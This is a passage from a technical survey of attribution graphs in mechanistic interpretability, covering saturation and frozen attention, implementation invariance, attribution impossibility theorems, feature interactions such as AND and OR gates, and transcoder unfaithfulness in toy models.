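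We can draw this function as an attribution graph by treating the ReLU as a feature. At $x = 2$ its preactivation is −1, so it is inactive and the graph leaves it out. The output is then just its constant, 1, and $x$ has no edges. If we add the inactive feature back, the edge from $x$ to its preactivation is −2, which together with the constant of 1 gives the correct −1. But the edge from the feature to the output is zero, because an edge's weight is proportional to its source's activation. The path from $x$ to the output therefore contributes nothing, even though the sums at both nodes are exact.

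An attribution of zero is right for small changes to $x$ around 2, which don't affect the output, but wrong for removing $x$, which lowers the output from 1 to 0. Integrated gradients isn't neutral between these questions either, because its answer depends on the baseline. It gives 1 with a baseline of 0, 0.5 with a baseline of 0.5, and 0 with a baseline of 1.5.

Language models contain this pattern. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, Ameisen and colleagues found that features for familiar people and facts suppress "can't answer" features. The model's answer to a question about Michael Jordan depends partly on these suppressed features being off, but the default graph doesn't include them. The researchers found them by comparing prompts about known people with prompts about an invented one, "Michael Batkin", and looking at features that were active on at least one prompt of each pair, which in effect supplied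 a better baseline. *EAP-GP* (2025) addresses the same flatness, known as saturation, in methods that find circuits from gradients.

Freezing causes violations even where every feature is active. In the normalization example, source Q had an edge of zero even though removing it changed the target. Freezing attention can hide features that matter more. When asked which year World War II ended, with 1945 as option B, Claude 3.5 Haiku answered "B". The graph linked the answer to a feature for tokens that follow "(b)", which hardly explains how the model chose that option. Ameisen and colleagues found three features that are active on the correct answer to multiple-choice questions, and interventions showed they were crucial. These features probably act by changing where the model attends, which the graph treats as fixed. A missing or zero edge is therefore poor evidence that a feature has no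 effect on the original model.

### Implementation invariance

Attribution graphs violate implementation invariance, and there is a good case that they should. Sundararajan and colleagues give a pair of networks that makes the disagreement concrete:

$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1) - 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)\big)$$
$$g = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - 1) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)\big)$$

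The first network subtracts 1 after its first hidden unit, and the second subtracts it before. Their internal values differ when $x_1 < 1$, but both networks output zero in that case, so their outputs agree on every input. In the table, the hidden units are the features and the input is $x_1 = 3$, $x_2 = 1$, where both networks output 1.

| | Network $f$ | Network $g$ |
|---|---|---|
| Edge from the first hidden unit to the output | 3 | 2 |
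| Edge from the second hidden unit to the output | −1 | −1 |
| Constant at the output | −1 | 0 |
| Influence of $x_1$ on the output | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| Signed path contribution of $x_1$ | 3 | 3 |
| Integrated gradient of $x_1$, baseline zero | 1.5 | 1.5 |

The two networks have different edges and influence scores, but the signed contribution of the whole path is the same because it is the gradient times the input, and both networks have the same gradient. Freezing can make this contribution differ too. Suppose a model computes $x^2$ by giving $x$ an attention weight equal to $x$. With the weight frozen, the contribution at $x = 0.5$ is 0.25. If an MLP computes the same square, and transcoder features follow the curve closely, the contribution is about 0.5.

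Sundararajan and colleagues argue that such differences are undesirable. Initialization alone can determine which of two sets of weights training reaches, even when both compute the same function, and they think the credit an input gets shouldn't depend on that. This is convincing for crediting inputs, but an attribution graph is supposed to describe the steps in between, which differ in this example. Setting the first hidden unit to 2 lowers the output of $f$ to 0 but leaves the output of $g$ at 1, so an identical description of the mechanism for both networks would be wrong about at least one of them.

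A more suitable requirement would be that explanations agree whenever two networks use the same algorithm. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, try to make this precise. They count two interpretations as equivalent if all of their possible implementations are equivalent. They then use the models' representations to estimate whether two models share an interpretation, without specifying that interpretation.

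A harder problem is that attribution graphs also change when the model doesn't. Ameisen and colleagues graphed one prompt about capital cities with two kinds of transcoder, and the average path length from the tokens to the output was 2.3 with cross-layer transcoders and 3.7 with per-layer ones. In the per-layer graph, features for Copenhagen activated a feature for Denmark, and the two then reinforced each other over several layers. This loop was absent from the cross-layer graph. If the original model does contain the loop, the cross-layer graph misdescribes the model. The graph also depends on dictionary size. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all twelve. Features became more specific as the dictionaries grew, so a larger dictionary would divide the same step among different nodes.

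These differences can't be differences in mechanism, because there is only one model. They would be harmless if the graphs described the same steps at different levels of detail, but the axioms give us no way to check whether they do. Even without transcoders, there may be no single correct explanation. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks on simple Boolean functions, keeping the networks small enough to list every candidate explanation. They found several circuits that reproduced the same behavior and several interpretations of the same circuit.

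### The impossibility theorem

Completeness can even get in the way of predicting what a model would do. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, consider someone who wants to know how a model responds when one input changes by a limited amount, for example whether its output rises or falls. The person sees only the attribution and has to choose between two possible behaviors. The theorem has three premises:

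- The attribution is complete and linear. Linear here means that if the model is a sum of separate functions of each input, each input's attribution depends only on its own function.
- The baseline gives some weight to values outside the range of changes in question.
- The class of possible models is rich enough to combine any behavior within that range with simple piecewise linear behavior outside it. Ordinary ReLU networks of moderate size qualify.

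Under these premises, any rule for choosing between the two behaviors satisfies

$$\text{true negative rate} \leq 1 - \text{true positive rate}$$

when each rate is taken at its worst over the possible models. A coin flip does equally well.

With one input, completeness fixes the attribution at $F(x) - F(x')$, which depends only on the model's outputs at the input $x$ and the baseline $x'$. Suppose the baseline is 0 and the input is 2. One model's output rises steadily from 0 to 1 over this range, while another's rises from 0 to 2 at the midpoint and then falls to 1. The attribution is 1 for both models, but a small increase in the input raises the first model's output and lowers the second's. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that for any attribution and any local behavior, there is a model that has both.

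The theorem covers the worst case, so these methods might do better on trained networks. The researchers tested this by training ten networks on each of eight datasets. Integrated gradients and SHAP, which are both complete and linear, were close to random guessing at identifying whether raising an input would raise the output and whether the output was sensitive to the input. Simpler local methods such as the plain gradient did better on some of the tabular data. On images, every method was close to chance. For small enough changes, the gradient provably identifies whether the output is sensitive to an input, which complete and linear methods can't guarantee.

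The theorem doesn't cover a single edge, because the target's preactivation is linear in its sources and the third premise therefore fails. Bilodeau and colleagues list linear models as a case where attributions are reliable.

The theorem doesn't apply to the whole graph as an explanation of the original model, because the first premise fails. Contributions along paths don't add up to the change from a baseline. They behave more like gradients, which the theorem doesn't cover. The premises about models and baselines plausibly hold, since the original model's output is a complicated function of any one feature's activation, and zero lies well outside a small range around the activation of an active feature. If a researcher replaced these contributions with integrated gradients from a zero baseline in the original model to fix the saturation problem, the theorem would apply.

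The graph escapes the theorem but can still be unreliable, because frozen derivatives lack the gradient's guarantee for small changes. Suppose one head always attends to a source with weight 0.5, and another with weight $1 - a/2$, where $a$ is the source's activation. At $a = 1$ both heads pass on 0.5, so their edges are identical. At $a = 1.2$ the first passes on 0.6, as the edge predicts, but the second passes on 0.48. The graph alone can't show which head is which. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend evaluating the model repeatedly on changed inputs, and the equivalent for a graph is to intervene on the original model.

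### What axioms can decide about causes

Several recent papers question whether attributions should have to satisfy these axioms. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (Taimeskhanov and Garreau, 2025) argues that the axioms are too restrictive. It proves that for a smooth model, any attribution satisfying completeness, dummy and linearity equals the gradient times the distance from the baseline, plus a remainder. If the attribution also responds smoothly to changes in the model, the remainder is at most proportional to the model's curvature. The remainder is zero for a linear function, so all methods satisfying these axioms would agree on an edge weight. It can be large for a whole language model, where the axioms constrain attributions much less.

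They also show that completeness without a baseline is contradictory. No input affects a nonzero constant function, so every attribution should be zero, but completeness requires the attributions to add up to the constant. This is why a preactivation can't in general be just the sum of its incoming edges.

*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that when inputs are strongly correlated, no ranking of them can be faithful to each model, stable across equally good models, and decisive about every pair. The proof relies on the fact that equally good models can rank the same inputs in opposite orders. The result would apply to attribution graphs if equally good transcoders ranked the same features differently.

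The survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) concludes that every attribution method makes assumptions, and that choosing a method amounts to choosing axioms. It overstates the work of Bilodeau and colleagues when it cites them for the view that a few reasonable requirements are incompatible. Integrated gradients satisfies both completeness and linearity, and their theorem is about how little such attributions reveal. But the survey's advice to report the assumptions along with the scores suits attribution graphs well, because a graph depends on a zero baseline, a list of frozen operations and a particular dictionary.

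Sarpong and Commey also distinguish attribution from causal effects, which need not satisfy the axioms. In the earlier example of a feature with a threshold of 5, the effects of removing its two sources add up to 14, although the activation was only 10, so a method that reported these effects correctly would violate completeness. For this reason, when Michiels, Ismail and colleagues (2026) compared attributions with true causal effects in simulated data in *Causal Integrated Gradients*, they compared only the rankings. Their method, which follows known causal links between inputs, violates the dummy axiom because an input that the model never uses directly can still get credit if it causes one that the model does use.

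The axioms can be used to identify some unsafe inferences from a graph, such as dismissing a feature because it has no connection to the output. But they can't establish a causal claim about the original model, because they are properties of the method, and whether they hold doesn't depend on how that model behaves when someone changes it. *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations* (Palumbo, Mangal et al., 2024) proposes a different kind of axiom, which requires a description to approximate the network's computation piece by piece, so that the pieces still match when combined. Whether a description meets those axioms depends on the network, so one has to test it on that network.

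## Worked cases of features that act jointly

Two sources act jointly when the effect of removing one depends on whether the other is present. An attribution graph cannot record this, because every edge has a single source. Small examples show the errors this causes, and experiments on language models give some idea of how much those errors matter.

### One graph for two rules

Suppose a target feature receives an input of 1 from each of two sources, X and Y. If its threshold is 1.5, the target activates only when both sources are active, but if the threshold is 0.5, either source is enough.

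| Sources present | Preactivation | Active with threshold 1.5? | Active with threshold 0.5? |
|---|---|---|---|
| X and Y | 2 | yes | yes |
| X only | 1 | no | yes |
| Y only | 1 | no | yes |
| neither | 0 | no | no |

The threshold of 1.5 gives AND, and the threshold of 0.5 gives OR. On a prompt where both sources are present, the two graphs are identical, with two edges of value 1 into an active target. The edges therefore don't show whether removing X would turn off the target.

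This OR concerns only whether the target is on. Removing X still lowers its activation from 2 to 1, so the activation itself is additive. In a full OR, the output saturates, and a second source adds nothing once one is present:

$$\min(1, x + y) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x - y)$$

At $x = y = 1$ the output is 1. Removing either input leaves it at 1, and removing both lowers it to 0. As in the earlier one-input example of saturation, the ReLU is off at this point, so both inputs contribute zero to the output. A researcher who removed the inputs one at a time would confirm both zeros and might wrongly conclude that the output doesn't depend on either input.

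The corresponding AND is $\mathrm{ReLU}(x + y - 1)$. At $x = y = 1$ each input contributes 1, and removing either one lowers the output by 1. In both examples, the contributions correctly predict the effect of removing either input alone. Their sum predicts a drop of 0 for OR and 2 for AND when both are removed, but the true drop is 1 in each case.

### The interaction term

The interaction of two inputs is the part of their joint effect that isn't the sum of their separate effects:

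$$I = F(1,1) - F(1,0) - F(0,1) + F(0,0)$$

The interaction between two inputs is $f(1,1) - f(1,0) - f(0,1) + f(0,0)$. For AND this is $1 - 0 - 0 + 0 = +1$, for OR it is $1 - 1 - 1 + 0 = -1$, and for the plain sum $x + y$ it is $2 - 1 - 1 + 0 = 0$. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Distributing Synergy Functions*, treat this formula as the two-input case of a general decomposition that splits any function into a constant, a separate effect for each input, and an interaction for each group of two or more inputs. They show that under modest assumptions this is the only complete account of interactions relative to a given baseline.

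The same quantity can also be written as

$$I = \big[F(1,1) - F(0,1)\big] - \big[F(1,0) - F(0,0)\big]$$

The left bracket is the effect of removing $x$ when $y$ is present, and the right bracket is the effect of adding $x$ when $y$ is absent. Only the first effect is nonzero when $x$ and $y$ combine as an AND, and only the second when they combine as an OR.

Experimenters who remove components often compare the joint drop with the sum of the single drops. The joint drop minus this sum equals $-I$, so the joint drop is smaller than the sum for an AND and larger for an OR.

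### How attribution methods divide the credit

The Shapley value, a rule from game theory for sharing a payoff among players, averages an input's effect over every order in which the inputs could be added. With two inputs, it is the average of the two brackets above, which is 0.5 for both AND and OR. It is also 0.5 for each input of $(x + y)/2$, whose inputs do not interact.

Interaction indices add a number for each pair of inputs. Janizek, Sturmfels and Lee (2020), in *Explaining Explanations*, proposed one called Integrated Hessians, which applies integrated gradients twice. The first pass attributes the output to $x$, and the second attributes that attribution to $y$. With a baseline of zero the result is

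$$\Gamma_{xy} = x y \int_0^1\!\!\int_0^1 \alpha\beta \, \frac{\partial^2 F}{\partial x\, \partial y}(\alpha\beta x, \alpha\beta y)\, d\alpha\, d\beta$$

For the product $xy$ at $x = y = 1$, the mixed second derivative is 1 and the integral is 1/4. The pair gets 1/2 because both orders, $x$ then $y$ and $y$ then $x$, are counted, and each factor keeps 1/4. The table compares this split with other ways of dividing an output of 1.

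| | AND | OR | Product $xy$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 1 each | 0 each | 1 each |
| Shapley value | 0.5 each | 0.5 each | 0.5 each |
| Shapley interaction index | 0.5 each, pair +1 | 0.5 each, pair −1 | 0.5 each, pair +1 |
| Shapley–Taylor index | 0 each, pair +1 | 1 each, pair −1 | 0 each, pair +1 |
| Integrated Hessians | 0.33 each, pair +0.35 | 0.67 each, pair −0.35 | 0.25 each, pair +0.5 |

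All three indices get the sign of the interaction right, but the amount of credit they move from the inputs to the pair is a matter of convention. The Shapley interaction index adds the interaction to the ordinary Shapley values, so the total for AND is 2. The Shapley–Taylor index brings the total back to 1 by giving each input only its effect when added alone. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn argue that if a function is purely an interaction, all the credit should go to the pair. The product $xy$ is purely an interaction because it is zero whenever either factor is zero, but Integrated Hessians leaves half of the credit with the factors.

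The Integrated Hessians entries for AND and OR also depend on smoothing the network. A ReLU network is piecewise linear, so except at the kinks its second derivatives are zero, and methods based on them find no interaction. Janizek and colleagues therefore replace each ReLU with a smooth curve, without retraining the network. The table gives the limits as that curve approaches the ReLU.

Janizek and colleagues use XOR, which outputs 1 when exactly one of two inputs is on, to show why it is useful to measure interactions as well as attributions. Integrated gradients gives the same attributions when both inputs are off as when both are on. The interaction of −2 shows that the inputs cancel each other when both are on. In another example, a transformer correctly judged the review "this movie was not bad" to be positive. The interaction between "not" and "bad" was positive, although "bad" by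 itself is negative.

Interactions arise inside a network in the same way. Tan, Maynard and colleagues (2026), in *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?*, consider two edges that enter the same component and change its input by $\Delta m_1$ and $\Delta m_2$. For small changes their interaction is approximately

$$I \approx \Delta m_1^{\top} Q \, \Delta m_2$$

where $Q$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the output with respect to that component's input. It depends on both changes at once, so no score for a single edge can contain it. The formula assumes a smooth function. For a feature with a hard threshold, $Q$ is zero on either side, and the interactions in the examples above come entirely from crossing the threshold.

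### Products and frozen attention

Scoring each feature with a single number fails for products even when there is no threshold. For example, $xy$ is 6 at $x = 2$ and $y = 3$. Gradient times input assigns 6 to each factor, which counts the product twice. The half rule of Arora and colleagues assigns 3 to each factor. Treating $x$ as a constant assigns 6 to $y$ and 0 to $x$.

Removing either factor lowers the output from 6 to zero. Gradient times input predicts both removals correctly but gets the total wrong, and the half rule gets only the total right. Freezing $x$ gets the total and the removal of $y$ right but predicts that removing $x$ has no effect. No pair of attributions can match both removals and the total, because the two drops add up to 12 and the output is 6.

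An attribution graph freezes the attention weights, so edges through an attention head reflect only the content that the head moves. Suppose a head attends to the word "Sally" with weight 0.8, and the content there would add 5 to the "Sally" logit at full weight. The edge from that content to the logit is 0.8 × 5 = 4. Suppose also that a feature marking the word as an aunt's name raises the attention weight from 0.1 to 0.8. Removing this feature would lower the logit by 3.5, but the feature has no edge through this head.

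Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) found a similar case in Claude 3.5 Haiku on the "Aunt Sally" prompt, described in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*. They chose the heads that did most to carry "Sally" to the end of the prompt, roughly 3–10% of all heads. They then scaled down the features for names of aunts and uncles on the first "Sally", but only where these heads compute their attention, so the content the heads would carry stayed the same. The model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted generic names for aunts. The original graph did not include these features' influence on attention.

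### Attributing attention to pairs of features

Kamath and colleagues extended attribution graphs to explain where heads attend. Before a head's attention weights become percentages, they are scores, and each score is a product of two vectors, one from the position that is attending (the query) and one from the position it might attend to (the key). If the residual stream at each position is a sum of feature vectors, the product expands into a sum over pairs:

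$$\text{score} = \sum_i \sum_j a_i \, b_j \; u_i^{\top} W_{QK}\, v_j$$

Here $a_i$ and $u_i$ are the activation and vector of a feature at the query position, $b_j$ and $v_j$ are those of a feature at the key position, and $W_{QK}$ is a fixed matrix for the head. The sums also include a bias and an error term at each position. Each term belongs to a pair of features, so there is no need to credit only one of them, and removing either removes the term.

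On a longer version of the prompt that included an "Aunt Mary Sue", two kinds of feature pair drove attention to "Sue". A "Mary" feature at the query matched a "token after Mary" feature at the key, and features for an aunt's or uncle's name at the query and key matched each other. The cross terms, such as "Mary" with an aunt's name, were weak. Scores for individual features would have shown that all four were important, but not which pairs mattered.

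For the multiple-choice question about the end of World War II, the "correct answer" features that the original graph had missed guide attention. On the key side, they raised the attention score even when paired only with the query's bias, and raised it further when the context called for a multiple-choice answer. The heads thus generally tend to attend to correct answers. Kamath and colleagues supported this account by suppressing the "correct answer" features on option B and adding them to another option. They couldn't explain how the model had computed those features, because error nodes obscured the inputs.

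A clear case of joint action is a question about whether the color of a banana is yellow, because the answer depends on both the color and the fruit. The model answers "Yes", or "No" when the question has "red" instead. In both graphs, similar features on the word "banana" feed the features that lead to the answer, so the edges don't explain why the answers differ. They differ because one set of attention heads attends to "banana" and carries the information when the color matches, and another set does so when it doesn't. Adding a "red" feature and suppressing a "yellow" one on the query side was enough to change "Yes" to "No".

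This extension has several costs:

- There are many pairs. If 200 features are active at each position, a single head has 40,000 pairs to consider for every two positions. Ameisen and colleagues had anticipated this problem as a quadratic explosion in complexity.
- The method explains scores, which then compete for a fixed total of attention. With two positions whose scores are equal, adding 2 to one score raises its weight from 0.50 to 0.88. If that position is already 4 ahead, the same addition raises its weight only from 0.982 to 0.998. Kamath and colleagues have no automatic way to find the features that made a model ignore the other positions.
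- The number of routes through successive heads grows exponentially with the number of layers between two features. To find out which heads carry an edge, Kamath and colleagues placed sparse autoencoder features at every layer, so that several heads in one layer can share an edge, but no edge runs through a chain of heads in successive layers. Without transcoders, contributions through the MLPs are no longer linear, and they may hold only for the prompt at hand.

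In return, the researchers know how much each head adds to an edge. This would reveal cases like the earlier example, in which two heads' contributions of +1.2 and −1.2 cancelled and the edge was zero.

### A conjunction with its own node

An attribution graph can represent joint action if the transcoder has a feature for the combination. Ameisen and colleagues found such features when Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One path in the graph computes the last digit of the sum, and others estimate its size. On the last-digit path, features for numbers ending in 6 and in 9 feed a "\_6 + \_9" feature, which feeds features for sums ending in 5. The researchers call combination features like "\_6 + \_9" lookup-table features because each stores the result for one combination of inputs.

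They also explain why the model needs this intermediate step. Suppose a feature's preactivation $h$ is a constant plus a contribution from each of the two numbers. For any numbers $x$, $y$, $z$ and $w$,

$$h(x, y) + h(z, w) = h(x, w) + h(z, y)$$

because both sides contain the same four contributions. If both terms on the left exceed the feature's threshold, at least one term on the right must exceed it too. A feature for "the sum is 5" should be active for 1 + 4 and for 2 + 3. It would then also be active for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, whose sums are 4 and 6. No feature that reads the two numbers directly can therefore detect a sum in one step. Ameisen and colleagues call this the parallelogram constraint.

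The argument compares four prompts, so it needs more than the linearity of a single graph. Each number's contribution must be the same whatever the other number is, so attention patterns and normalization denominators must stay roughly constant across the prompts. That is plausible for short sums in a fixed format, but it could fail if attention depended on both numbers.

With lookup-table features, the model can compute the sum as an OR of ANDs. Each lookup feature detects one combination of digits, and a feature for sums ending in 5 receives input from "\_6 + \_9", "\_7 + \_8" and others. Only one of these combinations can occur in a given sum, so adding their contributions causes no error.

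Interventions supported this structure. When the researchers set the features for the final 6 to the negative of their usual values, the "\_6 + \_9" features weakened, as did the features for sums ending in 5 and in 95. The features for a sum near 92 stayed mostly intact. The model confidently answered 98, which has the correct tens digit and the last digit of 9 + 9. Ameisen and colleagues warn against overinterpreting this result, because suppressing the 9 gave 91 where the same logic would predict 92.

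The node doesn't remove the ambiguity of the first example, because the edges into "\_6 + \_9" look the same whether the feature needs both digits or only one. The researchers knew it needs both because they had plotted each feature's activity on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. When they had only examples from ordinary text, they mistook a "\_6 + \_9" feature for one that detects any sum ending in 5. Few topics other than arithmetic allow such a complete check.

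Giving every useful combination its own feature also requires a large dictionary. *PolySAE* (2026) instead adds quadratic and cubic terms to a sparse autoencoder, so that pairs and triples of features make their own contributions. The learned interactions reflected more than which features tend to occur together. An attribution graph based on such a model would need edges with more than one source.

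### Logic gates in language-model circuits

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, looked for AND and OR gates among the connections between attention heads and MLPs. They added a third kind of gate, the ADDER, whose inputs contribute independently.

Their method uses two kinds of intervention, corresponding to the two brackets in the interaction formula. Noising starts from a normal run and replaces one activation with its value from a corrupted prompt. Denoising starts from the corrupted run and restores one normal activation. Noising reveals every input of an AND, because losing any one turns the gate off, but it misses the inputs of an OR, because any remaining one keeps the gate on. Denoising reveals the inputs of an OR but misses those of an AND. Both reveal the inputs of an ADDER.

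Chen and colleagues first tested this on a one-layer toy transformer with two heads, using the same ReLU formulas for AND and OR as above. They compared three existing search methods in their usual noising form:

- ACDC, which removes connections one by one if their removal has little effect, found both inputs of the AND but only one input of the OR. Which one it found depended on the order of the search.
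- EdgePruning, which learns which connections to keep, had the same result, except that the choice depended on how the learning started.
- EAP, which estimates each connection's effect from a gradient, found both inputs of the AND and neither input of the OR.

EAP fails on the OR because it evaluates each connection while all the others are intact. Edge weights in an attribution graph also describe the unaltered run, so they miss a saturated OR too.

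The researchers then applied noising and denoising to GPT-2 Small on three tasks. One task was to complete a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". They classified connections found only by noising as AND, those found only by denoising as OR, and those found by both as ADDER. As a check, they removed one or two connections into the same component, 30 times for each component. For AND gates, removing two did about as much damage as removing one. For OR gates, removing one did little damage, and for ADDER gates, removing two did much more damage than removing one.

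The gates also fit earlier work on this task. Inputs to an AND gate usually came from heads with different functions. For instance, an induction head, which continues a pattern from earlier in the text, needed both a head that detects repeated words and one that tracks the preceding word. Inputs to an OR gate nearly always came from heads with the same function, so these heads seem to act as backups for one another. ADDER gates contributed far more to the output than AND or OR gates did.

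Combining the two interventions also made the search more repeatable. Chen and colleagues extracted 30 circuits with different random seeds and counted the connections that differed between them. For circuits of 1,000 connections on the Mary-and-John task, noising alone produced more differing connections on average than the combined interventions did, by 90 for EdgePruning, 22 for ACDC and 5 for EAP. The combined circuits reproduced the model's behavior about as well as the ones from noising alone, so testing for that behavior would not have revealed the missing halves of the OR gates.

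The study gives weaker evidence of how common each gate is. ACDC found about equal numbers of connections of each type, while EAP and EdgePruning found far fewer OR connections, so the proportions depend on the search method. The classification also depends on the cutoffs for the two lists of connections. If the noising circuit is larger than the denoising circuit, some ADDER connections are misclassified as AND. Chen and colleagues make the two circuits equal in size, which limits this error but is still an assumption. The interaction of two components can take any value, and the gates are reference points on that scale.

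### What joint ablations measure

Other studies compare joint and separate ablations directly, but their labels can be confusing. *Dissecting Jet-Tagger Through Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) studied a transformer that classifies sprays of particles in physics experiments. Removing two heads in its first layer together lowered the score by 0.73, while the drops from removing each one alone added up to 2.24. Removing at least one of the heads alone therefore lowered the score more than removing both, so removing the other head must have undone part of the damage. The paper calls this redundancy, but if the heads were redundant in the sense of an OR, where either one is enough, the joint drop would exceed the sum.

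*Empirical Margin Sensitivity* (2026) uses the same convention in a study of medical language models. In AlphaMed-8B, removing a group of attention heads and a group of MLP neurons together had an effect 1.8 (about 24%) smaller than the sum of their separate effects. The sign of this difference matches an AND, or two steps in one chain, where removing either part is enough to disrupt the result. This is a single unreplicated measurement, and the other models showed much smaller differences.

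*Unveiling Language-Specific Features in Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports the opposite pattern and calls it synergy. In some layers, removing the top two French features together raised the model's loss on French text by more than the sum of the increases from removing each one alone. On Spanish and Japanese text, the effects were roughly additive.

The French result has the sign of an OR, but it could also result from the choice of measure. Suppose a model chooses between two tokens. The correct token leads by 4 logits, and two features each contribute 2 of that lead. The features are additive in logits, but the loss rises by 0.11 when one is removed and by 0.67 when both are. The loss is close to linear for small effects, which could explain why the study found additivity on Spanish and Japanese, where removing French features had less effect. An interaction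 therefore always depends on the output measure, and logits are the natural measure for comparison with an attribution graph because the graph's output nodes are logits.

### How far effects add up

Interactions can involve more than two features, and 16 features have 65,536 possible subsets. Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *ProxySPEX*, reduced the computation needed to search for interactions by using a pattern they had observed. When a group of inputs had a large interaction, so did most of the groups formed by removing one member. This suggests that the interactions are more like AND and OR than like XOR, in which each input on its own has an average effect of zero.

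Their method masks random subsets of the input, fits decision trees to the model's responses, and extracts the interactions from the trees. Across four datasets, its explanations predicted the responses about 15–25% better than an additive fit. The researchers also applied it to the attention heads of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on exam questions. Interactions between heads in the same layer became more important in deeper layers, and accounting for interactions let them remove more heads than the additive fit did.

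The most direct evidence for features comes from Ma, Mei and Sala (2026), in *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations*. On each prompt, they took the 16 most active features of a sparse autoencoder at one layer and measured the model's response to removing each of 384 random subsets of them. They fitted an additive model to 256 of the responses and tested it on the other 128. They did this for six behaviors in each of three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters.

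The additive model's predicted ranking of the subsets had an average correlation of 0.978 with the true ranking, and adding a term for every pair of features raised this to 0.996. The pair terms helped in all 18 combinations of model and behavior. The sparse autoencoder's features were more additive than random rotations of the same directions. For subject-verb agreement in Mistral-7B, the additive model typically left 2% of the variance unexplained with the features and 12% with the rotations.

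A low figure doesn't rule out gates. If every subset of features is equally likely, an additive model explains two-thirds of the variance of a pure two-input AND or OR, so a few such gates among 16 features might leave little of the variance unexplained.

Ma and colleagues found that effects were much less additive when they added features to a model than when they removed active ones. They tested 1,024 combinations of 16 published steering directions (vectors added to a model's activations to change its behavior) in Llama-3.1 8B. On 1,400 difficult exam questions, the additive model left 64% of the variance unexplained, and its ranking had a correlation of 0.59 with the true one. Including terms for pairs of directions reduced the unexplained variance to 39% and raised the correlation to 0.78. When the researchers removed only half of each feature's contribution, the effects became more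 additive. Testing graphs by setting features to several times their usual values will therefore probably produce larger interactions.

These additive models also had an advantage over an attribution graph because their coefficients came from the measured effects of many subsets, so they describe each feature's average effect across different combinations of the others. For the AND at the start of this section, the best additive fit gives each input 0.5. The graph gives each input 1, because it describes only the run in which both are present.

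## Models built with a known mechanism

Nobody knows the computation of a trained language model in enough detail to judge whether an attribution graph is correct. Researchers can judge this for a model whose mechanism they chose, by training a transcoder on it and comparing the transcoder's features with the steps they built in. In two small models of this kind, transcoders reproduced the results of a computation through steps that the original model didn't use.

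### The absolute-value model

Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, used a model that takes the absolute value of every entry of a vector. This needs two ReLU neurons per entry:

$$y_i = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_i) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x_i)$$

Each entry in the training data has a fixed probability of being a random number between −1 and 1, and is otherwise zero. A transcoder trained on this data recovers the original neurons almost exactly.

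Olah then made one input appear again and again. This input, $p$, has a 1 in each of its first three entries and 0 everywhere else. When $p$ made up 5% of the data, the transcoder learned an additional feature that contributes

$$p \cdot \mathrm{ReLU}(\lambda\, p^{\top} x - b)$$

to the output. It detects $p$ and writes $p$, so Olah calls it a datapoint feature. The features for the three separate entries also shifted so that they were no longer active on $p$. The original model has no unit for $p$ and handles its entries independently, so the transcoder had memorized something that the original had not.

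Datapoint features form because training penalizes active features. A faithful transcoder needs three active features to process $p$, but a single datapoint feature is enough. Olah varied the amount of repetition and the strength of the penalty, and found that their product controlled whether datapoint features formed.

To see the effect on a graph, take $\lambda = 1$ and $b = 2$. At $p$, the datapoint feature receives 1 from each of the three entries and −2 from its constant, so its activation is 1 and all three outputs are correct. The table shows what happens when the first entry changes, assuming no other feature becomes active.

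| First entry of $p$ | Original model's first three outputs | Datapoint feature's first three outputs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (unchanged) | 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 |
| 0.9 | 0.9, 1, 1 | 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 |
| 0 | 0, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 0 |

An attribution graph for $p$ would have exact sums and no error nodes. It would also have a path from the first entry to the second output, although the first entry has no effect on that output in the original model.

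### Matching values and matching derivatives

Training compares the outputs of the transcoder and the original only at the training inputs. A correct output at $p$ leaves open how the output changes when the input moves away from $p$, which is what the Jacobian describes. Many training examples close to $p$ would expose a wrong Jacobian, but random inputs rarely have three entries near 1 and zeros elsewhere. For the first three entries, the two Jacobians at $p$ are

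$$J_{\text{original}} = \begin{pmatrix}1&0&0\\0&1&0\\0&0&1\end{pmatrix}, \qquad J_{\text{transcoder}} = \begin{pmatrix}1&1&1\\1&1&1\\1&1&1\end{pmatrix}$$

The output error is zero, but the squared differences between the Jacobians add up to 6.

Larger models can have the same problem. *Inverse Design for Conditional Distribution Matching* (2026) examines image generators trained to imitate other generators. In two cases with similar output errors (0.67 and 0.92), the Jacobian errors were 1.03 and 182.5.

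Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, ran a related test on a small language model trained on children's stories. Each of its MLP layers has 8,192 neurons, of which only eight can be active at once, so the vectors that a transcoder should find are known in advance. A transcoder with the same number of features and the same limit of eight had a normalized output error of only 0.01. Yet the average cosine similarity between a neuron's output vector and the closest one in the transcoder was 0.709 (1 is a perfect match). This average weights all neurons equally, including those that are rarely active, so some of the mismatch may involve neurons that hardly affect the output error.

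Olah's proposed remedy is Jacobian matching, which adds a penalty for the difference between the two Jacobians to the training loss:

$$\lVert J_{\text{MLP}} - J_{\text{transcoder}} \rVert_F^2$$

The penalty is the sum of squared differences between the two Jacobians, as used above. Calculating it in full would take too much compute for a large model, so Olah estimates it by multiplying both Jacobians by random vectors and comparing the results. In the absolute-value model, the penalty removed the datapoint feature, but the features for the three entries remained slightly inaccurate.

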